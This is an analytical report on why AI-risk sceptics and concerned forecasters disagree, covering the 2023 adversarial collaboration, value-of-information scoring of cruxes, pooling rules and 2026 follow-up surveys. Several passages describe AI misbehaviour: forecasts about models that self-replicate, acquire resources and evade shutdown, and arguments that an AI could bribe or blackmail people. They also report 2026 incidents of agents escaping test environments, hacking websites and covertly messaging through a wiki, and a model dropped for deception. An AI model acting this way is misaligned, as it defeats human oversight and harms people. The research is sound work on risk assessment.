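Several participants later wrote about the tournament, and their accounts suggest that the debate was less substantial than its four-month length implies. Damien Laird thought that engagement within teams declined over the months. Peter McCluskey noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and admitted being "unprepared to explain" why AI was underrated after spending so long among people who already agreed. Another participant complained that most of the worried camp had only a surface-level understanding of machine learning.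 A participant who had put the probability of extinction from AI at 22% suspected that others had treated the published estimates of about 10% mentioned in the question materials as the most extreme respectable answer.

The blogger Scott Alexander raised a similar doubt. Many participants might have been new to the arguments about extinction from AI, and a couple of months of discussing them alongside a dozen other questions might not have been enough to absorb them.

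### How the 2023 collaboration worked

The Forecasting Research Institute designed its next project partly to test these objections. The project, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, brought together 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants for eight weeks in April and May 2023.

The sceptics, nine superforecasters and two subject experts, came from the tournament. All had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, and they had stood out for reasoning well and being willing to work with others. For the concerned group, the team looked for people likely to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. It started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, then searched more widely for AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. Several of the people it chose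 had good public records on short-run forecasts.

The sceptics began with a reading list on AI risk that included Holden Karnofsky's essay series *Most Important Century*. Most of them also attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency.

Most of the debate took place on a private forum, where moderators opened threads on the main disagreements and stepped in when an exchange turned combative. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group. The two had to summarise each other's views and then look for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their forecasts of catastrophe. Moderators led about 35 of these one-hour calls.

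The team paid participants by the hour for up to ten hours a week. The median sceptic worked 80 hours, and the median concerned participant worked 31.

### How far the forecasts moved

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Extinction would count, and so would a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

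| | Median, start | Median, end | Mean, start | Mean, end | Range, start | Range, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |

How much the two groups converged depends on the scale. The gap between their medians shrank by about 20% when measured in percentage points, but by only 8% in log-odds. The linear pool of the medians fell from 12.6% to 10.1%, while the logarithmic pool hardly changed, from 1.8% to 1.7%.

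The medians also don't show how close the two groups came to overlapping. By the end, the most worried sceptic's estimate was 2% and the least worried concerned expert's was 2.4%. Within the concerned group, the highest estimate was more than 20 times the lowest. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that they were probably measuring many sets of views instead of two.

Even the small change in the medians had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six attributed the change to how governments and the public were responding to AI risk. That response grew quickly in the weeks after GPT-4 came out. One of these three had dropped from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown in AI research now looked more feasible. A fourth participant had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived. A fifth had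 moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that falls short of one, and the sixth gave no reason.

Five sceptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one changed a forecast only to correct a typing error. The group's median forecast rose while its mean fell, so the direction of the overall change depends on which average is used.

### Did they misunderstand each other?

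Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the disagreement. The tournament's critics thought the two sides had not engaged enough. If so, more time and better advocates should have brought their views closer together.

At the end of the project, the team asked all participants for the three best arguments on each side. The sceptics' list for their own side included the arguments that human extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is very hard, and that theory deserves little weight without real examples. Concerned participants gave much the same list for the sceptics' side.

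The sceptics could also summarise the case for concern. They mentioned the speed of recent progress, the difficulty of alignment, and the commercial pressure on developers to cut corners. They also mentioned instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown.

The concerned group's summaries did not perfectly match the sceptics' arguments. The sceptics had argued that 2100 is too soon for AI capable of causing extinction, but this was not a main theme of the summaries. Timing later proved to be one of the largest differences between the two groups.

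In the body of their report, Rosenberg and colleagues call this "moderate evidence" against the first explanation, but in the conclusion they call it "strong evidence". "Moderate" seems more accurate. A person can repeat an argument accurately without seeing why anyone finds it convincing, and some participants still felt misunderstood. Three of the 11 concerned participants and one sceptic were dissatisfied with the other group. The preparation was also uneven, because the sceptics got the additional reading and the sessions with specialists.

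Still, another 50 hours probably wouldn't have closed a gap this large. Discussion seems to have the most effect on people new to the subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a talk and debate at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The median estimate of existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%. Of the attendees who knew little about the topic, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. The audience was self-selected, but the contrast fits what happened in 2023, when nearly all the participants had already thought about AI risk and few changed their estimates much.

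### Did they expect different things by 2030?

The second explanation was that the groups disagreed about the next few years. If so, learning what happens by 2030 should bring their views closer. Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The team turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts and four into questions that people studied for about an hour. One of those four ran to 2070. Participants estimated how likely each event was, and how likely a catastrophe would be if that event happened.

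The groups did expect different things. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance, for example, that evaluators would find AI models able to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown in the real world, while the median sceptic gave 1%. (On the longer version of the question, the concerned median was 25%.)

But these differences explained little of the disagreement about catastrophe. No single answer to any question would have brought the two groups' median forecasts together. Even after the most alarming events, the median sceptic would put the risk at about 1.5% or less, and after the most reassuring one, the median concerned participant would still put it at 2%. By the team's measure, answering one of the best near-term questions would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant.

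That most reassuring event was the development, by 2030, of a theoretical solution to the alignment problem that most people who had studied it carefully thought should work. The median probability in both groups was 5%. If it happened, the concerned group's median probability of catastrophe would fall from 25% to 2%, while the sceptics' would stay at 0.1%.

The groups agreed about the chance of an early theoretical solution but disagreed about whether it mattered, so it is a mistake to treat forecasts of catastrophe as estimates of alignment difficulty. They didn't necessarily agree about difficulty in general, since some sceptics expected ordinary testing and imperfect safeguards to be good enough.

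Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask what people would believe if several surprising events happened together. A combination might narrow the gap more than any single event would. The seventy years between 2030 and 2100 also leave plenty of time for the groups' expectations to diverge again.

### Did they disagree about the longer run?

The third explanation had more support. The groups disagreed about what would follow the arrival of powerful AI, but hardly differed on whether it would arrive by 2100. The median sceptic gave it a 90% chance and the median concerned participant gave it 88%, with powerful AI defined as AI that outperforms people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work.

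At a participant's suggestion, the team surveyed everyone about a wider set of severe outcomes over the next thousand years. These were extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the population through misaligned AI or misuse, and average well-being falling below 4 on a 10-point scale.

| Chance of at least one severe outcome | Concerned median | Sceptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
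| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The rows do not add up exactly because each figure is a separate median. The concerned group expected the danger to come this century, with little danger after that, while the sceptics spread it over the whole millennium.

The near-agreement in the last row is the project's most surprising result, but it has limits. The category mixes extinction with outcomes that people could recover from, and the two groups may have had different outcomes in mind. For a collapse in well-being through human misuse of AI by 2100, the sceptics' median was 4% and the concerned group's was 2%. For an AI deliberately causing extinction by 2100, the sceptics' median was 0.02% and the concerned group's was 12%. There is also no evidence that anyone can forecast a thousand years ahead.

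Participants also estimated when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The median estimate was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. Three of the 11 sceptics said it would never happen. Not all participants thought this change would be bad.

Sceptics argued that it could take until 2450, even if powerful AI is likely by 2100, because the last few per cent of tasks might take a long time to master, as they have with self-driving cars, and because physical skill would lag behind mental skill. They also thought people might decide not to use such systems widely, or find them too expensive. The median sceptic saw a 20% chance that AI would be powerful but not widely deployed by 2100, compared with 4% for the concerned group. Members of the concerned group replied that an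 AI would not need robots, because it could act through computer systems or through people it bribed or blackmailed. They also expected AI to speed up its own development once it reached human level.

The groups also disagreed about an AI's goals. Sceptics thought that an AI could have almost any goal, and that few of those goals would require killing everyone. One pointed out that people kill the cockroaches in their kitchens, but nobody tries to hunt down every cockroach on Earth. Concerned participants answered that people control resources an AI would want and might fight back, so it would have reasons to remove them whatever its goal. They added that it might also kill people as a side effect of building on a huge scale, much as human construction destroys habitats.

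Forecasters who agreed about the long run might still disagree about what it means for risk. The team asked whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. The concerned group's forecasts ranged from 15% to 75%, and the sceptics' from 0.1% to 11.2%. Ten of the 22 participants said such growth would raise the risk of catastrophe, eight said it would lower the risk, and four said it would make no difference. The concerned group itself split six to five. Some participants took rapid growth as a sign that people had learned to control powerful AI, while others took it as a sign that dangerous AI was close.

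### Different starting points

The last explanation was that the disagreement about AI reflects a broader difference in worldview. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they differed about which claims are extraordinary. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. Concerned participants started from the observation that many large animals died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. On that view, the extraordinary claim is that people would remain safe alongside something much more intelligent than themselves.

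Sceptics tended to list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, then multiply their probabilities, while concerned participants tended to list the things that must go right for it to survive. A concerned participant called the first style of reasoning "default-success" and the second "default-failure".

Suppose, for example, that both sides agree that four independent failures each have a 30% chance of happening. If a catastrophe requires all four, its probability is 0.3⁴, or 0.8%. If any one is enough, it is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. The two sides could therefore agree on the probability of each failure and still give estimates of catastrophe almost a hundredfold apart, because they disagree about whether it requires all four failures or only one.

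The groups also trusted different kinds of evidence. Concerned participants gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments. Sceptics had seen many such arguments fail and wanted real demonstrations. Participants in both groups said they would take notice if people who reason like them changed their minds, but the median sceptic would not have changed their estimate if well-known alignment researchers became much less worried.

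These disagreements are about how the world works and have little to do with how much human survival matters. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought that a 1% chance of most people dying called for the same policies as a 25% chance. *Why They Disagree* (2025) found something similar when it used an algorithm to map the arguments that AI's critics and supporters made on Lex Fridman's podcast. The two sides differed mainly over causes and predictions, and only secondarily over morals.

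Rosenberg and colleagues do not know why the two groups had different starting points, but they mention training, social incentives and personality as possible explanations. The sceptics spent longer on each question and met more of their deadlines, which might mean they were more conscientious. However, 22 people are far too few to establish a link between personality and views on AI.

The worldview explanation fits the evidence well but is the hardest to test. The team noticed the pattern while reading what participants wrote, and had not measured their general outlooks beforehand. A stronger test would be to first ask people about slow change, theoretical arguments and past technologies, then check whether their answers predict their AI forecasts.

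### Criticisms of the project

The most basic criticism is that the team selected people for disagreeing. It looked for sceptics with estimates below 1% and concerned participants with estimates above 10%, so a large gap was built in. This would be a serious fault in a survey of expert opinion, but it makes sense for a project that aimed to find out what drives the disagreement. However, the project included few people with intermediate views, who might have explained each side to the other.

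The concerned experts may have made similar errors because staff at Open Philanthropy, the funder, recommended or approved them, and many people in its network read the same work and know one another. If the correlation between their errors were 0.5, 11 people would be about as informative as two independent ones. Researchers employed by the funder would also make up the panel that decides whether AI has caused a catastrophe.

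Rosenberg and colleagues, who disclosed the arrangement, recruited this way because critics had complained that the tournament lacked people who could argue well for AI risk, and the funder's staff knew people who could. This addresses the complaint, but concerned experts from elsewhere, such as academic machine learning, might have argued differently or changed their minds more readily.

The team kept the groups small so that people could engage deeply. With 11 on each side, one person's change of mind can shift a median noticeably, and the team could not reliably distinguish between most of the near-term questions. Some answers were also unstable. When concerned participants had ten minutes to consider a scenario in which AI kills large and growing numbers of people in two separate events, their median estimate was that it would raise the risk of existential catastrophe to 37%. When they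 had an hour, their median estimate was 17%, below their starting point.

Nine of the 11 sceptics were generalists, and some acknowledged the limits of their technical knowledge. One described a forecast about computing costs as "completely outside of my area of expertise". The reading, the specialist sessions and the two subject experts in the group helped, and the sceptics could explain the case for concern afterwards. It is hard to say whether more technical knowledge would have made them more worried. Their main arguments were about how slowly societies adopt technology and how difficult it is to kill everyone, and machine-learning researchers have no special authority on either.

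The concerned group knew more about AI than the sceptics, but had no more of a track record on questions that run to 2100.

Some readers also objected to the focus on extinction. One thought extremely bad outcomes were perhaps five times as likely as extinction, and might have agreed with the concerned group about such outcomes while giving a much lower probability of extinction. The team had partly anticipated this objection by asking about the deaths of more than 60% of humanity within five years. The median was 32% for the concerned group and 1% for the sceptics, closer together than for existential catastrophe but still far apart.

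### What the failure to converge means for pooling

The groups did not converge, so anyone combining their estimates still has to choose a pooling rule. The project gives some help with that choice.

The lasting disagreement further weakens the case for extremizing. If each side had known facts that the other didn't, eight weeks of discussion should have spread most of them, apart from company secrets, and moved the forecasts. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that Aumann's theorem about disagreement is hard to apply in practice because people rarely have identical priors and it can be hard to make everyone's honest estimates common knowledge. The 2023 participants had repeatedly seen each other's estimates and reasons, so different priors are the more likely obstacle here.

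The lack of movement does not show which average to use, because people might hold their ground whether they support rival accounts, have already weighed the other side's arguments, or are simply stubborn. Their arguments are more informative. "Default-success" and "default-failure" are different models of how a catastrophe would happen, and a compromise between them describes neither. If both models deserve substantial weight, the linear pool of 10.1% therefore summarises these two groups' views better than the logarithmic pool of 1.7%.

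Even if the sceptics and the concerned experts had agreed, that would not have shown which side was right. The Harvard audience, for example, moved sharply in one direction, but no one learned whether that direction was correct.

The choice of question matters as much as the choice of average. The table pools the two groups' medians with equal weights.

| Question | Concerned | Sceptical | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
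|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 32% | 1% | 16.5% | 6.4% |
| At least one severe outcome by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 21% | 17% |
| At least one severe outcome within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 35% | 35% |
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 88% | 90% | 89% | 89% |

The two averages differ by a factor of six on the first question but match to the nearest percentage point on the last two. The choice of pooling rule therefore makes little difference to the estimate of whether powerful AI will arrive, but a large difference to the estimate of whether it will destroy humanity this century. The 2023 project did not ask how likely practical alignment methods are to be good enough by the time powerful AI arrives.

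## Which near-term events would bring the camps closer together?

Debate barely changed the two groups' views in the 2023 collaboration, but events might change them more. Participants had forecast 33 cruxes quickly and four in depth, and the team needed a way to score these cruxes to find out which events would matter most.

### What an answer is worth to one person

Value of information measures how much a person expects their forecast to change when they learn whether an event happens. It is low, making the event a poor crux, if the event has no bearing on their forecast or if they are already almost sure whether it will happen.

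Rosenberg and colleagues asked each participant for the probability of a catastrophe, P(U), the probability of the candidate event, P(C), and the probability of a catastrophe if that event happens, P(U | C). They calculated the probability of a catastrophe if the event does not happen, because a consistent forecaster's answers must satisfy:

P(U) = P(C) × P(U | C) + P(not C) × P(U | not C)

In an illustrative case, a concerned participant puts the risk at 25% and gives the event a 20% chance. The participant would lower the estimate to 6.2% if the event happens and raise it to 29.7% if it does not. Weighted by their probabilities, these two estimates must average to the current one (0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%), because a participant who expected the estimate to fall on average should already have lowered it. A small chance of a large fall therefore has to be balanced by a large chance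 of a small rise.

This participant expects to move by an average of 7.5 percentage points. The institute used a logarithmic measure instead, because a change from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%:

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U | not C), P(U))

D(p, q) = p log(p / q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p) / (1 − q))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the expected improvement in a forecaster's logarithmic score from replacing forecast q with forecast p, if p is right. With base-10 logarithms, D is 0.054 if the event happens and 0.0025 if it does not, so the value of information is 0.0127. Learning for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe would be worth 0.244 to the same person, so the crux is worth about 5% as much as that certainty.

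The typical concerned participant could get about that much from their own best question. The equivalent figure for the sceptics was 9.5%, which corresponds to someone at 1% who gives an event a 20% chance and would move to 3.4% if it happens and 0.4% if it does not. The sceptics' figure is higher only as a share of what a perfect answer would teach them, which is little because they were already so confident.

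A question can also have zero value of information, if its answer would not change a forecaster's estimate. In the project's published data, the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, one sceptic puts the risk of catastrophe at 3% and the chance of a wave of serious AI-enabled cyberattacks at 15%, but would still put the risk at 3% if the attacks happened.

### What an answer does to a disagreement

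Value of discrimination measures how much two people expect an answer to reduce their disagreement:

VOD = G(now) − [w × G(if C) + (1 − w) × G(if not C)]

G is the sum of the divergences between the two forecasts in each direction. This simplifies to the difference between the probabilities times the difference between the base-10 log-odds. The weight w is a combined probability for the event, which the institute calculates from the geometric mean of the two people's odds.

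A crux is convergent for a pair of participants if its value of discrimination is positive, meaning they expect to disagree less once they know the answer. It is divergent if the value is negative. The institute calculated the value for all 121 pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant.

For 49 of the 121 pairs, the best convergent crux was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, or a similar evaluator would find by the end of 2030 that leading models can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown. That count combines the quick and longer versions of the question. No other question was best for more than seven pairs.

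The table shows the median pair on this question.

| | Sceptic | Concerned participant | Gap in points | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 0.493 |
| If an evaluator finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 0.696 |
| If no evaluator does | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.401 |

The sceptic gives the finding a 15% chance and the concerned participant gives it 31.5%, which combine to 22%. The expected value of G is then 0.467, about 5% lower than now. Rosenberg and colleagues convert this to a drop in the gap from 22.7 points to 21.5, though weighting the two gaps in points directly gives 21.7. If each new crux removed another 5% of the remaining disagreement, halving it would take about 13 cruxes.

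The alarming result would push this pair further apart. They would come closer only if evaluators found nothing, and nearly all of that movement would come from the concerned participant.

Even that small convergence depends on whose probability one uses for the event. The expected gap stays at 22.7 points with the concerned participant's 31.5%, but falls to 20.9 with the sceptic's 15%. The measure shows convergence because it uses a lower probability than the concerned participant's.

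The most divergent crux, the question expected to widen the disagreement most, is whether at least three of five named alignment researchers will say by 2030 that their estimate of the risk has halved. The median pair on this question was a concerned participant who put the risk at 30% and a sceptic who put it at 0.0000001%. The concerned participant's estimate would fall to 15% if the researchers changed their minds and rise to about 34% if they did not, while the sceptic's would not move. Both thought a change of mind unlikely, so the expected gap grows from 30 percentage points to about 33.

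"Divergent" therefore describes an expectation. If the researchers did halve their estimates, this pair's gap would halve too.

### Alignment research and demonstrated harm

The table gives each group's median answers to the questions most closely related to alignment. The last column is the expected change in disagreement for the median pair, so a minus sign means convergence.

| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned, sceptics | Concerned group's risk: if yes, if no | Sceptics' risk: if yes, if no | Change in disagreement |
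|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20%, 3% | 6%, 32% | 0.10%, 0.10% | +10.3% |
| Most people who have studied a theoretical solution to alignment agree it should work | 5%, 5% | 2%, 24% | 0.10%, 0.10% | +2.0% |
| A capable language model provably never describes violence | 10%, 5% | 8%, 24% | 0.10%, 0.10% | +1.3% |
| A leading model shows it can deceive human experts for a sustained period | 15%, 5% | 18%, 21% | 0.22%, 0.10% | −0.5% |
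| A developer tries to disable its own costly model after it seeks power | 30%, 5% | 30%, 18% | 0.20%, 0.12% | −2.0% |
| An evaluator finds that models can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25%, 1% | 25%, 23% | 1.0%, 0.10% | −5.4% |

The three kinds of good news about alignment would greatly reassure the concerned group but would not change the median sceptic's estimate. Demonstrations of danger would raise the sceptics' estimates, but their median would still be 1% or lower.

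This fits the sceptics' doubts that AI would seek power by default or could kill everyone. After the opinions of other superforecasters, their most informative question was whether top superforecasters would come to expect, with more than 90% confidence, that a technology capable of human extinction will exist by 2100. An AI that swung an election on its own initiative also ranked high. The concerned group already expected AI to become dangerous, so what it most wanted to know was whether anyone could align it. (A declared war between major powers was an exception. It would have raised the group's median to 40%.)

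Each group's best question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. One sceptic explained that the alignment researchers seemed to think very differently, so the effect on the sceptic's own view of their changing their minds would depend on their reasons.

Each group also misjudged how much the other would learn. If we keep the sceptics' own reactions to METR's finding but use the concerned group's probability for it, the question's value to the median sceptic rises more than a hundredfold. This is because the concerned group expected a finding that the sceptics thought very unlikely.

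When Rosenberg and colleagues redrew their small sample many times, only a few questions stayed near the top of the ranking.

These scores all concern catastrophe, but the same arithmetic would work for alignment difficulty. Suppose someone asks both camps in Example A whether, within three years, a training method will keep models honest on work that people cannot check. The optimists give this an 80% chance, and would move from 90% to 97% if it happens and to 62% if it does not. The pessimists give it a 10% chance, and would move from 2% to 15% if it happens and to about 0.6% if it does not.

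The gap between the camps is now 88 points. It would fall to 82 if the method works and 61 if it does not. With a combined 40% chance that the method works, the expected gap is 70. This invented crux narrows the expected gap more than any of the real ones because the camps predict different results and each would move toward the other if its prediction were wrong. The expected gap shrinks whichever camp's probability one uses.

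### Why economic effects ranked low

Economic growth was a poor near-term crux, although it often comes up in arguments about AI risk. For the median person in both groups, learning whether the US economy would grow by an average of at least 4% a year between 2023 and 2030 had no informational value.

Many participants saw no clear link between economic growth and catastrophe. Others thought 4% growth would not be very surprising, since the United States had grown that fast in the late 1990s.

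Whether economic growth exceeds 15% in a single year by 2070 mattered far more to the concerned group. For the group's median member, learning the outcome would be about 9% as informative as a perfect answer, more than for any question that would resolve by 2030. It was also one of the most divergent cruxes, because participants disagreed about whether such growth would be reassuring.

Several other popular topics scored zero for both medians, including mandatory testing of AI systems before release and AI that writes successful apps and academic reviews. Poor question wording may explain some of these scores. Both groups considered instrumental convergence important, but a question about four peer-reviewed demonstrations of it scored zero. One participant thought such demonstrations would be easy to produce, and another said the answer depended entirely on who was judging.

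### Where the leading cruxes stand in late 2026

METR's question is still the most important one to watch, and part of it is now much less hypothetical. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes three major incidents in which AI agents got out of their test environments and took unauthorised actions, including breaking into websites. In one of them, OpenAI's agents used an old German-language wiki as a message board, and some of their edits imitated its administrator's name. The incidents were serious enough for METR's president to testify to a US Senate subcommittee (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

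These incidents make the median sceptic's 1% harder to defend. They also reduce the chance of the reassuring answer, which would have narrowed the median pair's gap. They do not settle the crux, because that requires an evaluator to conclude that models have all three abilities.

People may still disagree about what a positive finding means. One sceptic argued in 2023 that models might only barely have the three abilities, and that a positive finding would prompt people to strengthen safeguards. Some concerned participants said they would be less worried if, by 2030, evaluators were good enough to catch such abilities.

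The question about developers disabling a power-seeking model is also closer to a yes. OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra because tests showed it was deceptive, but deception alone might not count, because the question requires particular behaviour, such as hacking, taking over computing resources or manipulating people into acting for the model.

It is less clear whether the cruxes about good news on alignment have moved. David Dalrymple cut his estimate of extinction risk by far more than half in January 2026, but he is not one of the five researchers in the question. Nate Soares, who is one of the five, co-wrote the 2025 book that predicts everyone will die.

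One of the crux events, AI being responsible for solving a famous open mathematics problem by 2030, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seems to have happened. The concerned group gave this a 10% chance and the sceptics 20%. The AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem came more than three years before the deadline. By the groups' own forecasts, this should hardly change their views on risk. The concerned group's median risk estimate was 20% if the event happened and 24% if it did not, and the sceptics' median was 0.12% if it happened and 0.10% if it did not.

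### Agreement about capabilities

Views about AI's importance have changed since the collaboration. In its eighth survey, in April and May 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel repeated a question from nine months earlier about how much AI would affect society by 2040. Forecasters answered on a scale where level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

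The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took both surveys.

| | Mid-2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Gap | 0.36 | 0.17 | −0.19 |

The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, and the gap between the groups narrowed by about half. About three-quarters of individuals stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one.

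On some questions about timing, the superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts. They expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while the experts expect this by 2030. Both groups consider artificial general intelligence 80% likely to arrive this century. If it does, the superforecasters' median date is 2047 and the experts' is 2050.

The scale measures the size of AI's effects, good or bad, so none of this shows that superforecasters have become more worried about alignment. In the same survey, 70% of superforecasters and 58% of experts expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive.

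A small pilot study in 2025 tested the difference between capabilities and consequences more directly. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters whether AI progress would become three times as fast, meaning that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute measures how much more computing power older methods would need to match a newer model.

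The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When the researchers asked both groups to suppose that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the medians became 20.5% and 18%, narrowing the gap from 12 percentage points to 2.5. A good score on day-long research tasks would have changed their estimates little, because many forecasters already expected it.

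The groups remained far apart on what faster progress would do to society. Both estimated the probability of four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of Covid and a halving or doubling of the world's energy use within a year. The superforecasters' median estimates were all below 0.5%, and the experts' were all above 18%. When asked to suppose that progress became three or even ten times as fast, both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions, so the gap remained.

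One reason was that the experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence had arrived, while the superforecasters were split. The superforecasters also expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the extreme outcomes. Eighteen people are too few to give precise medians, especially when some of their answers differ by several orders of magnitude.

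*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a larger survey of economists, found the same pattern. It asked for forecasts under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, then split the variance in their forecasts of 2030 US economic growth by source. Disagreement about how fast AI would progress accounted for 0.3% of the variance, and disagreement about what a given level of progress would do to the economy accounted for 16.1%. Nearly all the rest was individual forecasters' own uncertainty. Some of the 16.1% may come from economists picturing different things under the same scenario, but Karger and colleagues think this effect was small.

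METR's recent assessments separate capability from danger in a similar way. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports fast gains in the skills needed for AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, but agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

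Better capability tests can settle much of the argument about timing. But to bring the camps together on alignment, tests would have to show whether training methods still work when models become more capable than the people who check them.

### Can AI systems answer conditional questions?

The search for cruxes is slow because people have to answer so many conditional questions. Ten yes-or-no events can combine in 1,024 ways, which is far too many for a human panel to work through, though an AI forecaster could easily give an estimate for each.

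AI systems are now close to the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the benchmark compares improving AI systems with human forecasts last collected in 2024. The institute acknowledges this and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of other tests, still places AI systems ahead of the public but behind the best humans.

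Alexander, writing in November 2026, reports that when the institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The researchers he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions. They were working on a benchmark that should give a better measure within a few months.

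Basic logic is probably not the main obstacle. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most language models correctly handle events that exclude or contain one another. The formula for the 25% case can also be used to check their conditional forecasts. If a system forecasts a 25% risk overall and a 20% chance of the crux, its forecasts are inconsistent if they put the risk at 6% with the crux and still 25% without it. People make such mistakes too. Karger and colleagues had to discard between 11% and 21% of the economists' distributions, depending on the question, because their answers did not fit together.

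A consistent forecast can still be wrong, and accuracy on one kind of question may not carry over to another. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that language models' forecasting ability varies greatly with the subject and how the question is framed. Conditional forecasts are also hard to score. If a condition has a 5% chance of being met, only about five in a hundred such forecasts can be scored. For forecasts about catastrophe by 2100, scoring those five would take decades.

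Conditional forecasts, whether made by people or AI, also do not show what causes what. If the US government passes strict AI rules by 2030, the rules might reduce the risk, but they might also be a sign that something alarming had already happened. Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most of their participants took such signals into account. The concerned group's estimate fell sharply when they were asked to suppose that alignment had been solved in theory, but that fall may therefore not show how much risk the solution itself would remove.

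Alexander describes how the institute is studying this problem by testing AI forecasters on *Freeciv*, a strategy game about building civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and replay it many times to learn both what usually follows an event and what the event causes. The real world is harder to forecast than a game, but the test could show how much less accurate AI systems are on conditional and causal questions than on ordinary ones.

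AI progress has been especially hard to forecast. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and the Navier–Stokes solution followed within months. For now, AI forecasters are better suited to proposing cruxes and checking people's answers for consistency than to supplying the probabilities.

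## What should a decision-maker do with divided estimates?

Decision-makers can't wait for the camps to agree, and the way they combine the estimates can determine what they do.

### How the pooling rule can choose the policy

Suppose a funder divides a fixed budget among three research agendas. The short agenda improves current training methods and helps only if alignment needs less than 6 years of work. The medium agenda develops new ways to oversee AI and helps only if alignment needs 6 to 24 years. The long agenda builds basic theory and helps only if alignment needs more than 24 years. The funder uses the timelines in Example B, where the camps' medians are 3 and 48 years.

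| | Under 6 years | 6 to 24 years | Over 24 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic camp | 84% | 16% | 0.1% |
| Pessimistic camp | 0.1% | 16% | 84% |
| Mixture | 42% | 16% | 42% |
| Logarithmic pooling | 16% | 68% | 16% |

Suppose also that an agenda's benefit grows with the square root of its funding, so four times the money does twice the good. If p is the probability of each case and x is the share of the budget that goes to the matching agenda, the funder wants to maximise

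p₁√x₁ + p₂√x₂ + p₃√x₃, where x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 1

At the best split, the funder can't gain by moving a little money from one agenda to another. The expected benefit of slightly more funding, p / (2√x), must therefore be the same for all three. That makes √x proportional to p, so each agenda's share is proportional to the square of its probability:

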